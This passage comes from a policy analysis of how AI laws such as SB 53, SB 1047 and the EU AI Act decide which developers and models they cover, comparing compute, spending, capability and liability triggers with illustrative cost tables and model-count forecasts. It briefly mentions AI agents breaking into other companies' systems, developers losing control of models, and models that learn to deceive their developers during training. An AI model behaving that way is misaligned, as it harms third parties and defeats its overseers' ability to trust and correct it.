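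*p* × *L* × *e* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*L* × *e*).

If complying costs $1 million, the loss would be $1 billion, and the duties would prevent 10 percent of it, *p* must exceed 1 percent for the duties to be worth their cost. The table shows how this break-even chance changes with the other two quantities. All figures are illustrative.

| Cost of complying | Duties prevent 1% of the loss | Duties prevent 10% | Duties prevent 50% |
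|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| $1 million | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $10 million | 100% | 10% | 2% |

In the bottom left corner, covering a model would not be worthwhile even if disaster were certain, while in the top right, a one in 5,000 chance of disaster is enough to justify covering it.

Using the figures in the middle of the table, leaving out a model with a 5 percent chance of causing the disaster saves $1 million but gives up $5 million in prevented harm, a net loss of $4 million. Covering a harmless model wastes $1 million, so a legislature could cover four harmless models for every model like this one and still break even. If the disaster caused $100 billion in losses, the legislature could cover 499 harmless models.

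Taken alone, this argument supports a low trigger. The case for a high one also requires *p* to rise with training compute. If it does, covering a model is worthwhile only above a certain amount of compute, and the trigger should be set there. Small biology models are a problem for this argument because their danger depends little on training compute.

The formula also counts a million dollars the same whether Google or a company with 40 employees pays it. If paying it leads the smaller company to give up on its model, *c* should also include whatever the model would have been worth.

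Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could accept all this and still reach opposite conclusions. A supporter might put *p* at 2 percent, think the duties prevent half the harm, and set *c* at only $1 million for extra testing, since large laboratories already do much of the work. The duties then prevent $10 million in expected harm for $1 million. An opponent might put *p* at 0.1 percent, think that published safety plans prevent 5 percent of the harm, and set *c* at $5 million to allow for open models that companies would no longer release. By the same formula, the duties then prevent $50,000 in expected harm for $5 million. Evidence could narrow the dispute over *c*, but it can do much less for *p* because there is no long record of AI disasters to estimate it from.

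Examining models before restricting them considerably lowers the chance of harm needed to justify the rule. Suppose an examination costs $1 million, restrictions cost another $20 million, and one covered model in 20 needs them. Imposing both on every model costs $21 million each, so at 10 percent effectiveness *p* would have to exceed 21 percent to break even. If only the models that need restrictions after examination receive them, the average cost falls to $2 million and the break-even chance to 2 percent. If the tests miss a fifth of the danger, the break-even chance is still only 2.5 percent. This is the best argument for a filter, but it holds only if the law waits for the results before imposing restrictions.

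### Duties that begin at the line

Biden's executive order worked almost purely as a filter. For a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a company had to tell the government about its training plans, report how it protected the model's parameters, and share its safety test results and any measures it took in response.

In the EU, every duty in Article 55 begins when a model crosses the threshold. Some of those duties make up the examination, which is itself expensive, as the code's teams of specialists and 20-day evaluations show. The security duties apply before the results are in. Heim and Koessler still judge that the Act mostly uses its threshold properly. They accept precautionary measures at the threshold, provided that regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary. The security duties are probably the easiest to defend, since a thief can steal a model before testing is finished.

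SB 1047 departed further from the idea of a trigger as a first filter, because it required a developer to build a shutdown capability before training began, when there was no model yet to examine.

SB 53 has the opposite weakness, because its trigger determines which developers are covered but nobody outside the company has to examine their models. A large frontier developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them and describes what it will do about the risks. The law then requires the company to follow its own plan. One can defend this as a way of gathering information, which Heim and Koessler count among a threshold's main purposes. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), likewise describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

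California may soon add the missing examination. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

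The announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would remove the filter and create the burden on start-ups that Transformer warned about. But the phrase may be imprecise, because the executive order behind the recommendations included a question about placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of *large* frontier developers.

### How legislators narrowed SB 53

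The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a revenue test of $100 million for SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and legislators later raised it to the present $500 million. The committee's final analysis, *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), lists the increase among many changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

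| Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|
| Large developers start at $100 million in revenue | They start at $500 million |
| The bill reached some models below the compute threshold | It excludes them |
| The attorney general could adjust by regulation who counted as a covered developer | The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
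| Developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally | They send the state confidential summaries |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum penalty of $1 million |

Only the first three changes concern coverage. The others cut the duties of companies that nobody doubted the bill should cover. In the formula, they reduce *c*, but dropping the audits probably reduces *e* as well.

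Lawmakers also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. For instance, a developer that loses control of a model must report it as a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. A year later, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Newsom's executive order asked for advice on widening the definition again.

The higher revenue test changed the opponents' arguments but did not end their opposition. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, critics who had warned in 2024 about harm to start-ups and jail time now complained about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and conflicting state laws, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's code as already compliant, while Anthropic supported the bill. Two technology industry groups,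 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, were still listed as opponents in September, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

### Correcting a wrong classification

The EU's Act provides three ways to correct a wrong classification. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. In that notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission disagrees, the duties remain. This procedure saves a provider limited work, because a convincing argument needs evidence about what the model can do, and gathering that evidence is much of the work the provider hopes to avoid.

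The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and reach. Under the Act, reach is presumed high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This is much quicker than amending the AI Act.

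The 10^25 figure has not changed since 2024. Neither the Commission nor any provider appears to have announced a successful rebuttal or the designation of a smaller model, though a provider whose rebuttal failed would have little reason to publicize the failure. Those who drafted the code's safety chapter asked for a faster way to contest the presumption, so they evidently found the existing procedure inadequate.

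California has no equivalent of rebuttal or designation. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations cannot avoid coverage by proving that the model is harmless, and the state cannot add a dangerous model trained with fewer. Only the legislature can correct either error, by changing the definitions for everyone.

The Department of Technology must advise it on that by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The register entry for these recommendations, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026. Newsom's November recommendations came from a separate process, which his order did not require to address the coverage definitions.

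Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should also aim for a definition of a frontier model that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page adds that a large frontier developer should be well-resourced. These instructions favor a threshold that rises as the leading models grow. They fit Transformer's plan for catching new abilities, but give the department little reason to recommend a lower threshold to cover smaller models with older abilities that are still dangerous.

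### The price of a line that moves

Heim and Koessler do not think it is obvious whether a threshold should move up or down. One reason to lower it is that more efficient training makes smaller models more capable, which raises *p* below the line. One reason to raise it is evidence that the covered models pose little risk. Another is that poorer developers start to cross the line, because the duties burden them more and regulators have more companies to supervise. Stronger institutions and better defenses against attack also matter, because they reduce the harm a given model can do.

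Leaving the threshold unchanged also creates a problem, because increasingly capable models can fall below it as algorithms improve. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its clear scope but warns that the law will need repeated updates, because algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates of nine months. A California bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, a year after the department's first recommendations. Over that year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to about 6 × 10^25 at the slower rate, or 4 × 10^25 at the faster one, to keep covering models of the same ability.

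A regulator could act sooner, but legislators deliberately gave up that option when they removed the attorney general's power. The Institute for Law and AI listed the usual objections to such powers in its comments on California's draft frontier policy report. Sudden changes make it hard for companies to plan, an agency may extend its authority beyond what legislators intended, and state agencies may lack the knowledge to update definitions well. The last objection applies to the arrangement California chose, because the Department of Technology's established job is to approve and oversee the state's own information technology projects.

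LawAI recommends predictable periodic reviews and fixed procedures for making changes. California's yearly schedule provides the reviews, but a developer still cannot know whether the legislature will act on a recommendation. Suppose a company starts a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in November, believing it is exempt, and the threshold drops to 5 × 10^25 in January. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so the new threshold could cover a model the company had planned and paid for under the old one. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying a lower threshold only to training that begins after they adopt it. The company would then know whether the law covered its run before it reserved the chips, but any dangerous model already in training would stay outside the law.

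## The case for triggering on the company, the capability or the harm

Some critics of compute thresholds would replace them with triggers based on how much a company spends, what its model proves able to do, or the harm the model eventually causes.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the frontier moves too fast for a definition based on models, even one that regulators keep adjusting. Three months later, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an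 illustration, and they say lawmakers could count spending on computing alone.

Their main evidence against compute triggers is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasoned before it answered. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They also expect endless disputes about which compute to count, such as when a developer uses one model to write training text for another or restarts a failed run from an earlier checkpoint. If a model goes on learning after release, every conversation with a user might count as training. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, lawmakers must decide whether to cover a small model built on it. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would arrange their training around the answers. Casper and colleagues warn that leaving repeated computations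 and abandoned branches out of the count would let developers hide much of their work from oversight.

Spending raises fewer of these questions. Even if OpenAI replaces its best model several times a year, no one doubts that it spends more than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that lawmakers would rarely need to revise a spending trigger, and that generalist legislators can follow a change in the leading companies more easily than a change in training methods.

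They also argue that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a skilled autonomous agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weaker model that knows some, which together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after shipping because of something the manufacturer does. Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model, because the developer can report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in whatever it is training, storing or running.

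A company-level test can still cover the wrong companies. Bommasani and colleagues warn that it may cover huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI, while a test based on headcount could miss OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting only spending on general-purpose AI solves most of this problem, since a carmaker with a $50 million AI project would not be covered. But spending, like compute, is an input, so a company that spends $1.5 billion and ends up with a mediocre model would still be covered.

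The test's omissions are the more serious problem. At the chip rents assumed earlier, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations, so a start-up that spent little on anything else could train a model with several times the compute of the American threshold and remain exempt. A company that distills someone else's model for a few million dollars would fall far below the spending threshold, as would a small team that fine-tunes an open-weight model for cyberattacks. A biology laboratory would be exempt however much it spent, because the sample text covers only research aimed at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model.

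Arnold and Bernardo (2025) prefer compute to company-level tests in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on California's draft policy report. They write that the special problems of frontier models come from the models themselves, and that the developers vary considerably. In response to the argument from o1-mini, they say that more computing at the time of use improves results, but that for any fixed amount of it, the model with more training compute still tends to do better.

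Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they "do not have any very good answer" if the ability to help build a bioweapon spreads to models well behind the frontier. They think a second company-based rule might work while only a few developers have such models. Once more do, the options they see are strict limits on who may possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty, or heavy spending on defending infrastructure. They maintain that the leading companies would still need special rules, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own.

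A company could also try to stay under the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already handle this by treating companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion attempts to be easy to notice in such a small industry. The calendar-year limit looks easier to exploit. A developer that spent $900 million every year would never reach the threshold, though lawmakers could fix that by counting spending over several years.

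### Regulating the capability

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in charge of defining frontier models. CAISI would consult the private sector, base the definition on abilities relevant to catastrophic harm, and update it regularly. Two models with the same abilities would then face the same rules, which might not happen under a compute threshold because a developer can shrink a large model and keep much of its ability. Methods for doing this include distillation, pruning (removing parameters that matter little) and quantization (storing parameters less precisely).

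Other product-safety laws work this way. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of children's products, which in the United States may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any accessible part. A toymaker knows that it makes toys, so it knows that it must test them. But if an AI law applies only to models with dangerous abilities and requires developers to test for those abilities, nobody knows whether a developer has to test its model until the model has been tested.

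If lawmakers leave the first test to developers, a developer gains by not testing. Suppose a thorough test costs $240,000, a bad result brings duties costing $10 million, and the developer thinks there is a one in ten chance of a bad result. The developer then saves an average of $1.24 million by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives perverse, especially since the public now relies on developers for most of what it knows about these dangers. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and hardly any reported that it did.

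The other option is to require every developer to test. A rough estimate of the cost can start from the EU's code, which sets four compulsory risks and about 20 working days for each evaluation. If three specialists at $1,000 a day work on each evaluation, testing one model for all four risks takes 240 days of labor and costs $240,000, not counting computing. Testing 10,000 new models and fine-tuned versions a year would then cost $2.4 billion. It would also need about 11,000 full-time specialists, and finding them may be harder than finding the money, since the EU's evaluation unit began enforcement with 36 staff.

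A quick automated screen would be much cheaper. At $5,000 a model, it would cost $50 million, and full tests on the 2 percent flagged would add $48 million. But any dangerous model that passed the screen would escape the rules, and the law would still have to require thousands of small developers and hobbyists to run the screen.

Arnold and Bernardo, along with Bommasani and colleagues, would therefore use compute as the first filter and capability to decide who has further duties. This avoids the circularity but brings back the gap below the compute threshold, which was the reason for turning to capability. Some proposals about who should do the testing also depend on a first filter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, at a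 scale of roughly five frontier laboratories. That is plausible for five laboratories, but it depends on an earlier decision about which five to test.

Capability test results also come too late to trigger duties about how to train the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive the developer, may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

The Center for Data Innovation's proposal also has two aims that could conflict even with better tests. It would base the definition on dangerous abilities and keep the category focused on a relatively small number of models. These aims are compatible while only the best models are dangerous. If 500 models could guide a novice through making a pathogen, CAISI would have to cover all 500 or acknowledge that its definition really depended on whether a model was at the frontier.

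### Waiting for use or harm

A law can also regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could cover far more harmless activity than a compute threshold does. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, health care and the like. A company that advertised a job on a social network might have had to write both documents, because the network's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The bill would have done little about catastrophic risk, since users usually can't detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training.

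David Sacks, the Trump adviser who opposes approval requirements, would rely on lawsuits after harm occurs. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked for an antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate. Sacks replied that they were free to slow down by themselves. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes him as writing that they should stop pretending they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability". He also thinks the danger is smaller than many people fear, which makes waiting look less risky. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

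Product liability lets people injured by a defective product sue its maker, and under the strict form they do not have to prove that the maker was careless. Legislatures do not need to list the dangerous models in advance. The developer of a harmless model pays no damages, and a tiny company whose model causes a disaster is as liable as Google. Liability also gives the developer, who knows the model best, a reason to take precautions. In terms of the earlier formula, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will spend *c* on safety whenever *p* × *L* × *e* is greater than *c*, which is exactly when covering its model would be worthwhile.

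This works only if the developer can pay. If its assets, including any insurance, are worth *A*, then

value of precautions to the developer = *p* × *e* × (the smaller of *L* and *A*).

In the earlier example, halving a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion disaster was worth $10 million to the public. The same precautions are worth only $200,000 to a company with $20 million, because bankruptcy limits its losses to what it has. It would therefore turn down a $1 million safety program that prevented $10 million in expected harm. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage, which is more than most small developers could pay, and a $100 billion disaster would be more than much larger ones could pay.

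Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, but they would need a trigger to decide in advance who must buy it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission whose views on liability Sacks endorsed, raised the possibility of criminal as well as civil cases. Prosecutors can charge an executive even if the company has no money, but they generally have to prove a guilty state of mind, and an honest misjudgment of risk would seldom qualify.

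Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, describes a different weakness. A developer that believes it is about to release something world-changing may not worry much about lawsuits, because it expects the world to be different by the time anyone could sue. Leicht regards this as an edge case, but it is the case that laws against catastrophe exist to address.

Harmless developers may also have to pay for insurance and legal advice under liability. Sacks's alternative would also keep the part of SB 1047 that many of the bill's opponents liked least.

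His position is also less absolute than the slogan. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, he told Bloomberg that he would accept some narrow rules, including transparency and audit standards, if the auditors had no ties to the AI companies. Like an approval process, an audit requirement needs an advance trigger, because someone must decide which companies to audit.

The EU will use liability alongside the AI Act's advance duties. From 9 December 2026, it will apply strict product liability to standalone software (Constantin 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability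 for severe harms as the backstop that gives other duties their force, and considers turning that principle into a workable standard the hardest part.

### Requiring both tests or accepting either

A law that requires a developer to meet two tests covers fewer harmless developers but misses more dangerous ones, while a law that accepts either test does the reverse. In the earlier example of a hundred invented models, five were dangerous, and the compute test covered four of those and 19 harmless ones. Suppose a spending test covers three dangerous models and ten harmless ones, and two dangerous and six harmless models meet both tests.

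| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Net gain if duties cost $1 million | Net gain if duties cost $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests required | 2 | 6 | $12 million | $4 million |
| Either test enough | 5 | 23 | $22 million | −$6 million |

As before, covering a dangerous model avoids $10 million in expected harm. Accepting either test is better than requiring both when the duties are cheap, but worse when they are expensive. Legislators who want heavy duties therefore have a reason to combine tests with "and", while those content with a short public report can use "or".

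Recent federal proposals mostly join their triggers with "and", so a developer must meet all of them to be covered. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, started with developers above 10^26 operations and added two higher tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer also needed more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, counted with its affiliates over 36 months. A "very large" developer needed more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Large developers had to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, and very large ones also had to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety continuously.

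The 36-month window covers a developer that spends $900 million every year. But a start-up that had spent $5 billion and sold $40 million in services would have avoided the higher tiers. The summary mentions a power for regulators to raise the thresholds but none to lower them, so they could have removed developers that were wrongly covered but not added those that escaped. Trahan has since revised the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, applies a $50 million revenue test even to its basic definition of a frontier developer. Under that draft, the same start-up would have no duties as a frontier developer.

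Coverage can also be adjusted without tests. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a law could release a model from some duties once it had been in use for months without contributing materially to a particular risk. This would use evidence to correct over-inclusion, but a harmless developer would still have to comply until that evidence was available.

### Four developers under each design

The four developers below are invented. The laboratory's model can carry out serious cyberattacks. The retailer has trained a large model to help shoppers, and the start-up has trained one to translate legal documents. Neither model has any dangerous ability. The distiller has copied much of the laboratory's skill at cyberattacks into a small open-weight model, and has $20 million in the bank.

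| Developer | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending | Training compute | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $20 billion | $15 billion | 10^27 | Yes |
| Retailer | $80 billion | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| Start-up | $30 million | $250 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |
| Distiller | $5 million | $8 million | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |

| Trigger | Laboratory | Retailer | Start-up | Distiller |
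|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Covered | Wrongly covered | Wrongly covered | Wrongly missed |
| More than $1 billion in AI spending | Covered | Wrongly covered | Exempt | Wrongly missed |
| Dangerous ability, with everyone tested | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Compute and dangerous ability | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Wrongly missed |
| Compute or dangerous ability | Covered | Wrongly covered | Wrongly covered | Covered |
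| Liability alone | Pays after harm | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays up to $20 million after harm |

Every advance trigger covers the laboratory, so the triggers differ only in how they treat the other three. The spending test exempts the start-up, as SB 53's revenue test mostly would, but covers the retailer. Raising the threshold to $5 billion would exempt the retailer and still cover the laboratory.

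Capability testing classifies all four correctly because the table assumes that the tests are accurate and that the distiller obeys an order to run them. The $240,000 test would take 3 percent of the distiller's yearly budget, and the regulator would have to send the same order to thousands of similar but harmless companies. Using compute first to decide who must test is far cheaper. The retailer and the start-up then pay for only one round of tests, but the regulator never orders the distiller to test.

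The distiller becomes liable only after an attack. If the attack does $1 billion in damage, the victims recover at most 2% of their losses, and only if investigators can trace the attack to the distiller's model.

A trigger based on a model's reach might cover the distiller sooner. Bommasani and colleagues discuss thresholds of this kind, such as the EU's rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users face extra scrutiny. They also suggest that sites hosting models could report download counts. A law could require testing once a model passed, say, 100,000 downloads, which would leave out the thousands of models that almost nobody uses. But an attacker needs only one copy of the distiller's model, and by then people would have downloaded 100,000 that no one could recall.

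## How many developers a fixed line catches as training grows

A compute threshold in a statute stays fixed while training runs grow, so more models cross it every year. How much this widens the law's reach depends on whether one counts models or companies. For example, one company, OpenAI, released both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within a month of each other in 2026. If several releases share one large training run, the state laws count all of that run's compute toward each release, so a single run can put half a dozen models over the threshold.

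Whether to count developers or models depends on the duties. In the EU, a provider must evaluate each model with systemic risk and produce a Model Report for it, so its workload grows with the number of models. In California, a large developer must write one framework for the whole company and a report for each release.

### Who is over the lines now

Published accounts disagree about whether any developer has crossed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The Brookings commentary *What is California's AI safety law?*, published after Newsom signed SB 53, states that no current model meets the threshold and puts it several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That was already out of date. The Center for Data Innovation reports Epoch AI's finding that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10^26 operations in February 2025, seven months before the signing. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024,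 was within a factor of three of the threshold.

Brookings also estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This conflicts with its other statement, which seems to treat the $500 million revenue test as a separate way into the law. That reading would bring in every large supermarket chain, but revenue matters only for a company that has a frontier model. Five to eight is still a reasonable estimate for the heavier duties, though the examples omit xAI, the first company to cross the threshold. The revenue test includes affiliates' sales, and xAI shares an owner with the social network X.

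More models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch had identified more than 30 publicly announced ones by June 2025. An equally good count would be harder today because it depends on developers publishing their training compute. Meta published this figure for Llama 3.1 405B, but Moonshot has not done so for Kimi K3.

The drafters of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to five to 15 companies. An October 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng counts only five (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI), but it also applies a second condition, proposed by Anthropic, of more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The article gives no method, and five looks too low. Amazon's Ergo scores within 5 percent of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the general index described earlier. K3.1 Pro has probably passed 10^25, so Ergo may well have too, and Amazon can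 easily meet the spending condition. Microsoft and Alibaba probably belong on the list, and Zhipu would join them in 2027 if its sales hold up. That would bring the total to nine, and a dozen would not be surprising.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Epoch projected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, was heavily used or cited, or cost a lot to train. The projection extrapolates from past trends in the size of the largest runs and in the models that follow them.

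In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected how much of the total supply of computing developers would devote to training each year, then divided that among runs of different sizes according to past patterns. Their 90 percent ranges for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expected more models to cross these lines each year than the year before.

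The forecasts agree fairly well. Epoch's count rises from 30 models to 200 in three years, a factor of almost 1.9 a year. At that rate, it would be about 56 in 2028, toward the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch defines the models it counts more narrowly, which may explain some of the difference.

Training runs seem to have grown about as fast as people expected in 2025. If Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is scaled up by the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Andreessen Horowitz cited in 2024, it reaches about 10^27 operations in November 2026, the same figure David Sacks gave for leading models that month. His number is round and Llama is only one possible starting point, so the match is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think the count has fallen behind the forecasts.

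If the number of models above 10^25 has grown at a steady rate from 30 in June 2025 toward Kumar and Manning's range, it is now between about 50 and 80. Epoch's figures imply roughly 10 to 30 models above 10^26, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. The table lists these counts beside rough estimates of the number of companies. The company estimates are less reliable, especially in the middle row, where revenue and spending don't help narrow down the companies.

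| December 2026 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 50 to 80 | 10 to 30 |
| Companies, compute test alone | 15 to 25 | 6 to 12 |
| Companies that also pass a revenue or spending test | 8 to 12 | 5 to 8 |

A revenue test exempts few companies at a 10^26 threshold, because few companies with very little revenue can pay for a training run that large. It exempts more at 10^25. Moonshot, with annualized revenue of about $300 million in June, would face Anthropic's proposed duties only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

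The Center for Data Innovation concludes from Epoch's forecast that a line meant for a handful of systems is on course to catch a couple of hundred. That may be right for models, but a dozen companies each releasing four covered models a year would pass 200 in a little over four years, even if no new companies joined them. The over-inclusion that worried SB 1047's opponents requires new companies to be covered, which the forecasts don't measure.

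The forecasts also assume that developers won't try to stay below the line. Brookings mentions a worry that some will train to just under 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million. If they do, the law will cover fewer models than forecast, and those that escape will be among the most capable models it doesn't cover.

### A line tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth.

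Suppose, for illustration, that each year developers release 10 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, another 20 between a tenth and a hundredth of its size, and another 40 between a hundredth and a thousandth. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A fixed line that starts at a tenth of the largest run would by then be at a hundredth of it, and at a thousandth after about 40 months, so the number of models it catches would rise from 10 a year to 30 and then 70.

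| Time | Fixed line, as a share of the largest run | New models a year over the fixed line | New models a year over the moving line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1/10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 20 months | 1/100 | 30 | 10 |
| After 39 months | 1/1,000 | 70 | 10 |

The industry in this example releases 70 models every year, so the fixed line catches seven times as many only because training runs have grown across the whole group. In reality, the number of developers may grow too. Even the moving line would then catch more, but it would avoid the increase that comes from larger runs alone.

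A moving line, like any threshold that rises, can release a model that has become no safer. If the largest training run uses 10^27 operations, the moving line is at 10^26. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the line rises to 5 × 10^26, and a competitor whose model used 3 × 10^26 loses its duties.

A moving line also makes planning harder, since a developer would need to know the size of another developer's largest training run. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish one threshold each year for training that starts the following year. The EU's exceptions to its fixed line are a looser version of a moving line, since they depend on how a model compares with the most advanced ones.

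### Adding a cost floor

Lawmakers can also limit how many developers a rule covers by setting a minimum training cost, like the $100 million one in SB 1047 and New York's original act. As computing gets cheaper, that minimum exempts larger and larger runs, and a run of 10^26 operations on newer chips can already cost less than $100 million.

In the earlier examples, 10^26 operations cost $139 million. Nvidia's newer B200 chip performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, more than twice as many as the chip in those examples. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of training. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, with the chip busy 40 percent of the time as before, 10^18 operations cost about $1.23 at 16 bits and 62 cents at 8 bits.

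| Chip, precision and hourly rent | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Line a developer actually faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chip, 16-bit, $2 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| B200, 16-bit, $4 | $123 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| B200, 8-bit, $4 | $62 million | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| B200, 8-bit, $2 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

In the last two rows, a run of exactly the size the legislature had in mind falls outside the law. The state laws count integer and floating-point operations alike and do not adjust for precision, so moving from 16 bits to 8 halves a run's cost without changing its official size. Chips are often harder to use fully at 8 bits, but even at 30 percent utilization the run in the third row would cost only $82 million.

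Rents can also rise. If a chip shortage pushed the rent of a B200 above about $6.50 an hour, the 8-bit run would cost more than $100 million and the law would cover it again. Under SB 1047, which used average cloud prices, two companies could have trained identical models a year apart and had different duties because rents had changed in between.

The floor's upward drift helps anyone worried about covering too many developers, but it is slow. If a dollar buys 30 percent more operations each year, a floor equivalent to 1.6 × 10^26 operations today will be equivalent to 3.6 × 10^26 in three years. Over the same period, a largest run growing 4.1-fold a year would go from 10^27 to about 7 × 10^28 operations. The floor would fall from about a sixth of the largest run to less than a hundredth. More models would still cross it every year, though somewhat later than they would cross a plain compute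 line.

A cost floor can also exempt one company and cover another that trained an equally capable model with the same number of operations, only because the first paid less for computing.

### The dispute over 10^25 in Congress

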